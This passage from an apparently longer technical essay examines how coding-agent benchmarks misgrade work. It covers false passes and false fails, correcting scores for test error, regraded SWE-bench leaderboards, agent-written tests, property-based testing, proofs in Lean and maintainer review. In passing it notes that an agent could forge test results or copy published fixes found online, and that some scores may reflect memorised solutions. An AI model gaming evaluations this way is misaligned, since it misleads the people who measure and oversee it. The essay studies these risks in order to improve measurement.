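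SplitBench can restrict which websites an agent contacts but not what it does there, so an agent could find a published solution on a site that the task needs. For 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench still relies on the original test program to report whether existing behaviour works. The agent's code could forge that part of the result, though not the result for the new feature.

The method is also a poor fit for set-up agents. SplitBench carries over the agent's changed files, but much of a set-up agent's work is installing software elsewhere on the system or leaving services running. Hiding the expected answers also might not expose an invented package if it produced the right outputs, so someone would still have to check where the package came from.

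This kind of separation can't remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately, so that neither the tasks nor their solutions reach the training data. But outsiders can't inspect a private benchmark for weak or overspecified tests, which they were able to do with SWE-bench.

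## What the two errors do to a score

A benchmark score counts every pass as a solved task and every failure as an unsolved one. False passes raise the score and false fails lower it. If researchers know how often each error occurs, they can use the score to work out what share of tasks the agent actually solved.

### From correct changes to a score

Let c be the share of an agent's changes that are truly correct, a the share of its wrong changes that pass, and b the share of its correct changes that fail. The correct changes that pass make up c(1 − b) of the total, and the wrong ones that pass make up (1 − c)a. Adding them gives the observed pass rate, q:

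q = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a

Solving for c gives:

c = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper. They use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is sometimes wrong.

Suppose two agents attempt the same 500 tasks. The tests reject 10% of each agent's correct changes, but they accept 30% of agent A's wrong changes and 45% of agent B's.

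| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| correct changes | 350 | 340 |
| correct changes that pass | 315 | 306 |
| wrong changes | 150 | 160 |
| wrong changes that pass | 45 | 72 |
| total passes | 360 | 378 |
| score | 72.0% | 75.6% |

A solved ten more tasks, but B scores higher because more of its wrong changes pass. This could happen if B's mistakes affect only unusual inputs while A's are more obvious. The formula recovers the true solve rates, which are (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 70% for A and (0.756 − 0.45) / 0.45 = 68% for B.

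If both agents had the same error rates a and b, the errors would shrink the gap between their scores but could reverse their order only by chance. With A's error rates, a true lead of 5 percentage points would appear as a lead of 3. For the same reason, correcting every score with one shared pair of error rates never changes a ranking. Applying A's rates to B would give B a corrected score of 76% and leave it in first place.

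### When the correction breaks down

The correction works only if a + b is less than 1. If a + b equals 1, a wrong change is as likely to pass as a correct one, and the score contains no information about c. The observed score also has to lie between a and 1 − b. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the estimate becomes negative if the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an automated judge found no faults in a batch where people had confirmed 23, and no formula could recover those faults from the judge's results.

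Dividing by 1 − a − b also magnifies chance variation. If the 500 tasks are a random sample, A's score of 72% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The margin is 6.6 points for A's corrected score of 70% and 8.4 points for B's corrected score of 68%, even if the researchers know a and b exactly. A small mistake in the rates can also change the ranking. If the researchers believed that a was 0.35 for agent A instead of 0.30, they would estimate that A solved 67.3% of the tasks and wrongly rank it below B.

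The error rates must also come from the same kind of cases as the score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of items from scientific reviews, then used them to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled set had none of the larger set's comparisons between two human reviewers, so the paper had to assume that the error rates applied to those comparisons too.

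*SALUS* (2026) used the correction to estimate the share of faulty tasks in benchmarks where models write database queries. People labelled a random sample of 200 tasks from each benchmark, which showed how often an automated auditor missed faults or raised false alarms. The corrected estimates were about 37% for the November 2025 version of BIRD and 27% for Spider. Correcting coding agents' scores this way would require people to judge a random sample of each agent's changes, including those that failed the tests.

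*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports similar difficulties in training models with imperfect checkers. A correction that uses both error rates becomes noisy as 1 − a − b shrinks. Another method, which needs only the false-fail rate, failed when the checker's wrong verdicts were tied to the model's typical mistakes, even though it was given the true error rates. Coding agents could cause the same problem if they tend to make the mistakes that tests miss.

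### The share of passes that are wrong

Of agent A's 360 passes, 45 (12.5%) are wrong. The rate a is higher, at 30%, because it divides the same 45 changes by all 150 wrong changes instead of all 360 passes. The 12.5% depends on the agent's ability as well as on the tests. The next table keeps a at 30% and b at 10% and varies only the share of changes that are correct.

| Truly correct | Score | Passes that are wrong | Failures that are correct |
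|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48.0% | 43.8% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 72.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 84.0% | 3.6% | 56.3% |
| 98% | 88.8% | 0.7% | 87.5% |

A weak agent produces many wrong changes, so false passes make up a large share of its successes. As agents improve, that share falls, and false fails may come to make up most of their failures. A smaller share of wrong changes among a newer agent's passes therefore doesn't show that the tests improved.

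Most studies examine only the changes that passed, so they report the share of those that are wrong. For instance, Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests and found that 68 of 877 accepted changes, or 7.8%, were wrong. Removing those changes lowered the three agents' average score by 4.5 points. The agents had made 1,500 attempts, so 623 were rejected. If all 623 were wrong, a, the share of wrong changes that pass, would be 68 out of 691, or 9.8%. If 100 of them were actually correct, a would be 11.5%. Wang and colleagues didn't check the rejected changes, so we can't tell from their data which figure is closer.

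Removing the wrong passes from a score corrects only one of the two errors. It would lower agent A's score from 72% to 63%, further from the true 70%, because the 35 correct changes that failed would still count as failures. Dividing 63% by 1 − b gives the true score, but someone has to examine failed changes to estimate b. When METR (2026) asked project maintainers to review agents' changes, it sent them only changes that had passed and assumed they would reject the rest. METR considered this assumption fairly reasonable because people had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, but later audits found that many remained.

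### Opposite corrections to the same leaderboard

Two studies have regraded the leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified, one with stronger tests and one with looser tests. Yu and colleagues report that the stronger tests from SWE-ABS rejected about a fifth of the previously accepted changes and lowered the top 30 scores by an average of 14.6 points. Aggarwal and Hu found that loosening the tests their judges had flagged would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, with a median of 45, or 9 points. Loosening tests the judges had not flagged would add only 2 to 6 tasks.

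The table shows the number of tasks, out of 500, that four of the submissions solved under each set of tests.

| Submission | Original tests | Stronger tests | Relaxed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 394 | 311 | 439 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 387 | 327 | 430 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 359 | 306 | 409 |
| Warp, June 2025 version | 355 | 263 | 401 |

With the stronger tests, TRAE fell from first place to fifth. With the relaxed tests, it rose from third to first on a leaderboard that included some newer entries.

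The stronger tests also suggest that a, the share of wrong changes that pass the original tests, differs between real agents. If both the original and the stronger tests rejected only wrong changes, TRAE produced 189 wrong changes, of which 83 (44%) had passed the original tests. Live-SWE-agent produced 173, of which 60 (35%) had passed. That would explain why live-SWE-agent overtook TRAE, much as correcting the scores puts A ahead of B. But the added tests may also have rejected some of TRAE's changes for harmless differences from the reference fix.

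Subtracting TRAE's 83 rejected changes and adding the 45 that passed the relaxed tests gives an unreliable total of 356 solved tasks. Yu and colleagues regraded only changes that had passed, and Aggarwal and Hu found the 45 among changes that had failed, so the 45 were never run against the stronger tests. If a fifth of them are wrong too, only 36 should count. The studies may also treat the same detail differently, because an added test can enforce a choice that Aggarwal and Hu would regard as open.

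Both adjustments are therefore probably too large. If neither study missed any other errors, TRAE really solved between 311 and 439 tasks, or 62% to 88%. A better estimate would require correcting each task's test suite, by adding missing requirements and removing unfair ones, and then running every change against it, including those that originally failed.

### What changes in rank mean

All 30 submissions changed rank under SWE-ABS's tests. Under the relaxed tests, 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places. These counts exaggerate how much the ranking changed, because many of the scores are nearly equal. UTBoost's added tests lowered the same 30 scores by an average of only 0.7 points, yet 24 submissions changed rank. Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings, which equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.98 for UTBoost's tests and 0.82 for SWE-ABS's, so of the two,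 only SWE-ABS changed the order substantially.

Even without any test errors, the original order of the top submissions would be uncertain. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of submissions on the tasks that only one of them solved. Neighbours in the top 30 had a median of 61 such tasks, but the median difference in their total scores was one task. With 61 such tasks, one submission would need to solve about 16 more of them than the other before chance became an unlikely explanation, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs came close. The leaderboard also records only one run for most combinations of agent and model, so a repeat run could change the order.

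Test errors change rankings much less when scores are far apart. Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 models that had used the same simple agent software and had original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. No model moved more than three places, and 17 didn't move at all. Test errors therefore make it hard to choose between two leading agents, but scores can still distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

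### The ceiling on scores

If every change is correct, c is 1 and the formula gives a score of 1 − b, so false fails limit the score of even a perfect agent. They tend to affect the same tasks for every agent, since a test that requires an unstated function name will reject almost any correct change.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit found 82 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks faulty. If no agent could pass those tasks and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. An agent with the best published score at the time, 80.9%, could then gain at most 2.7 points, rather than the 19.1 points between its score and 100%.

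This ceiling isn't exact, because some of the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may also be faulty. If an agent scores above it, the agent may have guessed what the tests expected, remembered the developers' fix or found it online, or the auditors may have been wrong about some tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score, more than the gap between most leading agents.

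Tasks that every leading agent fails aren't necessarily faulty. Liu and colleagues found 51 tasks that none of the top ten submissions had solved. Before any of those agents existed, annotators had estimated that a third of the 51 would take a person more than an hour, and that every task all ten solved would take four hours at most. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the 51 are just hard. However, hard tasks are also more likely to have overspecified tests, so a long time estimate doesn't rule out a fault.

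The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of those tasks were broken mainly because their tests were weak, which makes them easier to pass. An agent that failed all the other broken tasks could score at most about 77% according to the agent-assisted review, or 75% according to the engineers. If these estimates are right, the best agent passed at least 26 tasks that reviewers considered unfair or misleading.

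Memory and published fixes probably explain some of those passes. As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in April 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that its own checks had flagged possible memorisation in some of the benchmark's tasks.

Repairing the tasks can raise the highest score a model can reach. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' revised SWE-Bench Pro, with no access to published fixes. But when scores are this high, each remaining grading error matters more. Claude Opus 5 failed four tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 failed six, so two false fails could account for the whole difference between them.

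## New executable checks: purpose-written tests, comparison with a reference, and proofs

Instead of relying on a project's existing tests, benchmark builders can write a new check that also runs the agent's code. Someone still has to decide what counts as correct, and the checks differ mainly in how that person expresses the decision.

| Check | What someone has to supply | What it can still miss |
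|---|---|---|
| purpose-written tests | inputs and expected results for each task | behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| comparison with a reference | another program that already behaves correctly | errors that both programs share |
| properties of the output | rules that hold for every input | errors that break none of the rules or affect only rare inputs |
| relations between outputs | how the output should respond to a change in the input | errors that affect both outputs in the same way |
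| proof | a formal specification and a proof | behaviour that the specification leaves out |

### DeepSWE's hand-written verifiers

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has new tasks and new tests. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks across 91 active open-source repositories and five languages. Nobody has submitted solutions for these tasks to the projects, so an agent can't copy a published fix. Each task has a hand-written verifier, a program that checks what the agent's code does, not how it is written. Agents work without internet access and, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, never see the verifiers.

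Writing a fair verifier for these tasks is hard because the descriptions are short and the changes are large. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports a typical description of 302 words and a typical solution of 701 lines, compared with 189 words and 14 lines for SWE-bench Verified. An agent writing that much code makes many choices that the description doesn't settle, and the verifier has to accept every reasonable one.

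Two outside checks of the verifiers give different impressions of their quality. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to score the quality of three benchmarks' tests by reading them alongside the task descriptions and reference fixes. With some manual review, 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (97%) met the paper's standard, compared with 461 of 731 from SWE-Bench Pro (63%). *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead ran the verifiers on reference solutions with one piece removed. In 36 of 106 tasks (34%), an incomplete solution still got full marks.

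Running the verifiers is the more direct test, since a gap that is hard to see in the code becomes obvious when an incomplete solution passes. But some of the removed pieces may not have been necessary, and real agents may rarely leave those pieces out. The 34% is therefore not an estimate of how many wrong solutions pass, and it doesn't measure false fails.

Purpose-written tests can also contain mistakes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on reviving old software with coding agents, gives an example from circuit design. Three of its grading rules gave full marks for passing at least 90% of the cases. Getting 12 of 13 designs right was therefore enough, and a circuit passed despite a proven counterexample. A tolerance makes sense when two numerical results should roughly agree, but not when a single failure proves an error.

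Purpose-written tests suit almost any project that runs, including one with no tests of its own. Their main drawback is the expert time they require, because somebody has to understand each project well enough to write the task, a solution and a verifier.

### Getting agents to write the tests

Coding agents could provide this labour much more cheaply, and they already add many tests to real projects. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 sets of test-file edits from pull requests that five coding agents had written by July 2025. They searched the added lines for assertions, which check the results, and found only weak checks or none in 80.2% of the sets.

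For `split_bill`, a test with no check would call the function with 100 cents and 3 people and ignore the answer. A test with a weak check might confirm only that the answer isn't empty. Either would catch a crash but not a missing cent.

The 80.2% figure exaggerates the problem. The search covered only added lines, so it could have missed assertions already present in tests that an agent edited. Among newly created test files, where the search covered the whole file, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects one agent from 2025.

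Unlike Banik and colleagues, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) also examined tests by human developers, in *Testing with Coding Agents*. They compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved an agent with 95,759 that showed no sign of one, all from the same 391 Java repositories. New tests were more likely to contain a check if an agent had been involved, with an odds ratio of 1.71. For example, if 80% of the developers' new tests had a check, about 87% of the agents' would have one. Developers had also worked on the agents' pull requests and accepted them, so the result doesn't show what agents do alone. The checks could also be wrong or too weak.

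### How many errors agents' tests catch

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents' tests catch errors. They collected 165 command-line programs and wrote a specification for each, typically more than 5,000 words long. An agent received only the specification and had to write a complete test suite. The researchers then ran the suite on an average of 74 mutants per program, each breaking one requirement. They ignored any test that failed on the correct program, since a test that always fails would count as catching every mutant.

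| Model | Tests that pass on the correct program | Mutants caught | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | $0.89 |

The agents interpreted the specifications well. When Claude Opus 5 wrote a program from the same specifications, it passed 91.8% of the reference tests, but its test suites, which took 37 minutes each, missed nearly half the mutants. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol also run the correct program barely helped, raising the share of mutants it caught from 37.7% to 38.1%.

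Agents often missed errors because they tried too few combinations of inputs. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep should accept several files at once, but one mutant ignored every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 caught the error with a two-file test, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it tested the same command with only one file.

These mutants are probably harder to catch than most real bugs, because the researchers preferred mutants that only one reference test could detect, while a real bug may break many things at once. But the specifications were much better than those most projects have. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from the researchers' specifications and only 4.0% when it worked from the developers' own documentation. In a typical project, the documentation may therefore limit an agent's tests more than the agent's ability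 does.

### Whether agents' tests accept correct changes

A mutant can reveal a weak test but not an overspecified one. Lu and colleagues therefore tried agents' tests on changes that had passed a benchmark's official tests as well as changes that had failed them. Agents wrote new tests for 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, and the researchers ran those tests on 82,579 changes that agents had already submitted for the tasks. Of these changes, 27,749 had passed the official tests and 54,830 had failed.

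| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong changes rejected | Correct changes accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column is a strict standard, because each task has about 133 changes on average and one wrong verdict fails the task. The middle columns are more useful for judging a score. Suppose 70% of an agent's changes are correct. With GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, the agent would score about 39%, with 35 points from correct changes and 3 or 4 from wrong ones. With Claude Opus 5's tests, it would score about 51%. Both scores are far too low, mainly because of false fails.

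The official tests decided which changes counted as correct, so some of the apparent errors may not be errors. In one issue from the web server Caddy, the server wouldn't start if a setting listed several network addresses. The issue doesn't mention the order of the addresses or an error message for an empty setting. Unlike the official tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests don't check the order, so they accepted a change that the official tests reject. They also require the error message, so they rejected a change that the official tests accept.

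Agents' tests are too weak in one study and too strict in the other, likely because a 5,000-word specification leaves little to guess, while a short issue leaves the test writer to invent details. Many of the wrong changes in Lu and colleagues' collection were probably also easier to detect than a mutant that breaks a single requirement.

Better instructions help somewhat. Zhang and colleagues' system, Veritas, tells a model exactly what the verifier will be able to inspect, and instructs it to check only what the task requires and to make each comparison as loose as possible while still catching wrong answers. The researchers compared Veritas with seven ordinary coding agents, all using the model GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the official verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Veritas scored 0.72 and the ordinary agents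 scored between 0.40 and 0.69.

This was a fairly easy test for the verifiers, because they had to judge only the reference fix, an empty change and versions of the reference fix with one line missing. It included no correct solutions that took a different approach. Even so, the most common mistake among the agents' working verifiers was rejecting a correct change.

### When agents rely on their own tests

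BOBA-Bench, the benchmark described in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measures how agents perform when they have only their own tests to rely on. It contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result.

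On average, ten agents completed 95% of the requests when they attempted them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. A large drop is unsurprising, since an agent with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 independent requests would complete all of them only 36% of the time. The 51% is higher because a chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the tests, and agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes. They finished only 39% of the chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test.

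A separate experiment gives better evidence that undetected mistakes make later work harder. Three models attempted the same requests twice, once on code containing an agent's undetected mistake and once on the developers' correct code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the faulty code, although one model's difference could be due to chance.

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The agents' tests may well have helped them find mistakes earlier. By the time an agent submits, it has usually made its code and its tests agree, so a pass adds almost no information about whether the submission will pass the hidden tests.

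Telling the agents only that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the code, raised the share of chains they completed from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, they did about as well on the next request as if the mistake had never happened.

The hidden tests weren't perfect either. A model reran 1,733 doubtful cases among the 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 of them to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. If those judgments are correct, faulty tests caused about 17% of all the failures.

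### Comparing two programs

A check doesn't have to contain an expected answer for every input. Suppose an agent writes a function, `sort_numbers`, that should put a list of numbers in order. The following code makes up a random list and checks the result in four ways:

```python
xs = random_list()
ys = sort_numbers(xs)

assert ys == sorted(xs)                         # same answer as a reference
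assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))  # the numbers are in order
assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)               # no number is lost or added
assert ys == sort_numbers(xs[::-1])             # reversing the input changes nothing
```

A harness can run this thousands of times with different lists. The table shows which checks would catch four faulty versions of the function, given suitable lists.

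| Fault | Same as reference | In order | Same numbers | Reversed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drops repeated numbers | caught | missed | caught | missed |
| returns the list unchanged | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| always returns an empty list | caught | missed | caught | missed |
| sorts from largest to smallest | caught | caught | missed | missed |

The comparison with Python's own `sorted` caught all four faults. This is differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for differences. PatchDiff, which found differences between agents' changes and the reference fixes, works on the same principle.

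Differential testing can also cause false fails. If the task is to sort people by age, two people aged 30 can go in either order. Python's `sorted` keeps them in their original order, so a function that swaps them would fail the comparison even though it did what the task asked, much like change D for `split_bill`.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, use comparisons like these on a large scale. Their 69 tasks each contain between 5 and 15 steps, and an agent has several hours for each step. The source of the expected behaviour depends on the kind of work:

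- **New features.** For the database engine turso, the verifier compares results with those of SQLite, an established database program.
- **New versions of a standard.** For a Lua interpreter, it runs the Lua project's official test suites. Such collections are called conformance suites because they check whether any implementation follows the standard.
- **Moving old code to newer tools.** The verifier replays recordings of how the original program behaved, with adjustments for changes that the instructions mention.
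- **Making code faster.** The output must match that of the slower version exactly in 16 of the 18 tasks, and within a stated tolerance in the other two.

The agent's task and the verifier's checks both come from material the agent can read: the relevant standard, release notes or original code. The verifiers test a program only through its external interfaces, such as its commands and file formats, so they accept any internal design. Experienced engineers also reviewed every task twice. These precautions should reduce both false passes and false fails, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how many remain.

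Comparison takes little work once a suitable reference exists, and almost any working project can provide one for some tasks. If an agent's job is to speed up or reorganise code without changing what it does, the old version is the reference. The old version can't be the reference for the behaviour that a bug fix is meant to correct. A new feature has no old version to compare with, though another program may already offer the same feature.

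### Properties and relations between outputs

The second and third checks on `sort_numbers` are property-based tests. Each states a rule that the output must obey for every input, and a tool such as Hypothesis, for Python, generates the inputs. One rule is seldom enough. For example, a function that always returns an empty list passes the rule that the output must be in order, and a function that returns its input unchanged passes the rule that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. For numbers, the two rules together allow only the correct answer, and they catch every fault in the table.

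With properties, a tester also doesn't have to choose between a strict and a loose test for `split_bill`. The tester can take two rules directly from the issue: the shares must add up to the total, and no two may differ by more than one cent. Changes A and D obey both. Change C breaks the first rule whenever a split among 3 people leaves two cents over. That happens for a third of all totals, so testing ten random totals would expose C about 98% of the time.

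The rules don't cover Change B, which removed the error message for 0 people, so catching it would still need a separate test. A short set of rules is also much harder to find for a web page or a plotting library than for a function that sorts or divides.

The check that reverses the input is an example of metamorphic testing, which compares outputs of the same program. This method needs neither a reference nor a full description of the right answer. The check was the weakest in the table, but the method is more useful when the right answer is hard to work out, as in the survey's example of multiplying e^0.3 by e^−0.3.

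Another example is a JSON parser, which turns text such as `[1,2]` into a list that a program can use. Adding spaces after the commas, as in `[1, 2]`, shouldn't change the result. Putting another pair of brackets around the text should give a list whose only item is the original result. A parser that always returned nothing would satisfy the spaces rule but break the brackets rule. One that read every number as zero would satisfy both, so the tester would still want a few ordinary tests with known answers.

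All these methods can miss errors that affect few inputs. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues quantify this in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. If a bug affects a share ε of the possible inputs, k random tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. For example, 1,000 random tests miss a bug that affects one input in 10,000 about 90% of the time. Testers can do much better than random choice when they suspect where a bug is, but they can't anticipate every bug.

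### What a proof establishes

A proof can cover every input. It requires a formal specification, which states in mathematical language what the program must do. For `sort_numbers`, the specification could apply the same two rules to every list: the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program obeys the specification. A proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step is logically valid.

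Finding a proof can be very difficult, but checking it is automatic. If the checker accepts it, the program meets the specification even on inputs that nobody has tried. If nobody finds a proof, the program may still be correct. The checker will also accept a proof that a program is wrong, usually one input on which the program breaks the specification.

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should include tasks that require proofs. They point out that builders keep strengthening test-based benchmarks and finding more errors. For instance, when HumanEval+ added tests to HumanEval, about a third of the solutions that had previously passed failed. Each new set of tests is still finite, so some wrong program can always pass it. They accept that better tests close many practical gaps, and they don't propose abandoning tests.

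### Formal specifications for SWE-bench bugs

To show that the method can work on real software, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote Lean specifications for six bugs from SWE-bench, two each from SymPy, scikit-learn and Astropy. For each bug, they proved that the developers' fix meets the specification and that the original code doesn't. The specifications were short, with a median of 28 lines.

One SymPy function should list the derangements of a sequence, which are the rearrangements that leave nothing in its original position. The faulty code compared each candidate with a *sorted* copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself. That makes no difference if the sequence is already sorted. For the sequence (1, 0), the code compared the candidate (1, 0) with (0, 1), found no matching positions and accepted it, although neither number had moved. The specification requires that, for every sequence,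 no accepted candidate matches the original sequence at any position.

This specification would be a poor grader by itself. It restricts only what the function accepts, so a function that rejected every candidate would satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues deliberately specified only the rule that the bug broke, not everything the function should do. A benchmark would also need to require that the function accept every derangement.

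Tests could also have caught the bugs in these six cases. The projects' existing tests had missed them, but each SWE-bench task includes a fail-to-pass test that catches its bug. An ordinary test with the sequence (1, 0) would have exposed the derangement bug, but the specification would also rule out the same kind of error on any other sequence.

Amrollahi and colleagues also chose the six clearest of about twenty attempts. Some of the others depended on assumptions that didn't hold in the rest of the project.

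The same paper reports how often models could prove their own code correct on 189 small tasks from the Verina benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 29 tasks (15%). For another 113, its code passed the tests, but it found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The researchers believe most of that code was correct, so the result reflects the model's ability to write proofs more than the quality of its code. Claude Opus 4.6 is several generations old, and newer models may do much better.

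### Who checks the specification?

The main objection to proofs is that, although they remove the uncertainty about untested inputs, someone still has to write a specification that matches what the users wanted. A specification can be too weak, like the one that a function could satisfy by rejecting everything. It can also be too strict: if a specification for `split_bill` required the first person to receive the first leftover cent, change D would provably violate it, and the false fail would be just as unfair as before.

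Amrollahi and colleagues reply that a specification is easier to review than a test suite because it states the intended rule in one place, while a reviewer of tests has to work out the rule from examples. The specification's literal meaning is unambiguous, so reviewers can disagree only about whether the rule is right. An expert also has to review it only once, and every later model can then attempt the task. This argument is reasonable for a function with a short mathematical description, but weaker for most user requests, because the users have never decided exactly what they want.

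The proof also has to be about the program that people will run. SymPy is written in Python, but Amrollahi and colleagues proved things about Lean versions of its code, so a mistake in translation could make a proof irrelevant. For example, Java's standard binary search could fail on very large arrays for nearly a decade, because it added two numbers whose sum was too big for the computer's integer type. If a Lean version used integers of unlimited size, it would not have this bug, and someone could prove it correct even though the Java code was wrong. To grade agents with proofs, a benchmark would have to translate every submitted change accurately, or require agents to write in a language that a proof checker can handle directly.

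Proofs are therefore practical mainly for small, self-contained functions whose purpose is easy to state exactly. Nearly half of SWE-bench's tasks (1,083 of 2,294) involve mathematical Python libraries, where Lean's large collection of mathematics would help. It is much harder to prove things about code that spans many files, stores data or does several things at once, and Amrollahi and colleagues describe the tools for this as unfinished. Proofs about code also help little in judging a set-up agent, whose job is to get libraries and services working on a real machine.

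## Review by people and by models

Tests, comparisons and proofs all check what a program does. A developer deciding whether to accept a change also considers whether it answers the request, fits the rest of the code and will be easy to maintain. Suppose the documentation for `split_bill` says that everyone pays the same amount. If a fix charges the leftover cents to some of the people, that sentence becomes wrong, but no test fails. Tests also miss a fix that duplicates a function the library already has or leaves debugging messages behind. A person or a model has to read the change to notice these problems.

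### What happened when people reviewed agents' changes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and found none ready to merge.

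Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests, and one of the four still got the core functionality wrong. All four came with too few tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three broke the project's rules on formatting or types. METR estimated that making a passing change mergeable would take 26 minutes on average. Four changes is a very small sample, the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

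METR's 2026 study was much larger and used real maintainers as reviewers. Four of them, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They worked on GitHub as they normally would and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They couldn't run the project's automated checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to reject a change for lacking new tests, which favoured the agents.

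As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with mergeable changes for 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models scored 34.9 percentage points lower when a maintainer's approval was required, or 24.2 points lower after the adjustment. This works out to an average score of about 58% from the tests and 23% from the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

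The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% comes from only 47 fixes. That gives it a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's published error bars leave out. If the true rate were 55%, the model in the example would score 62% instead of 50%, and if it were 81%, the model would score 42%. This error is too small to explain the gap between tests and maintainers, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain.

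The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance long-winded or at odds with the project's conventions. GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with code quality than the Claude models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, was the newest model in the study, so today's agents may do better.

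METR also looked briefly for false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. METR hadn't chosen these changes at random. The result is also hard to reconcile with the audits that found overspecified tests in a large share of the benchmark.

### Is an unmerged first draft a failure?

Neither study let the agents respond to a review. Human developers usually get comments, revise their work and submit it again, and the 47 original fixes may have gone through several rounds before anyone merged them. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of mergeable work, and expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems.

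Whether a rejected draft is a failure depends on how people intend to use the score. Someone who wants to merge an agent's changes without reading them should count it as a failure. But if the goal is to save time, a draft that needs 26 minutes of repair might be good enough when the whole task would take more than an hour, although reading the draft takes time too.

But many of the rejected changes still needed substantial work. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable. Even when METR counted every change they put above 80%, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. METR suggests that a future study could measure how long it takes to reach a finished change, including revisions. That would be closer to how people work with agents, but someone would have to review every version.

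### How much reviewers disagree

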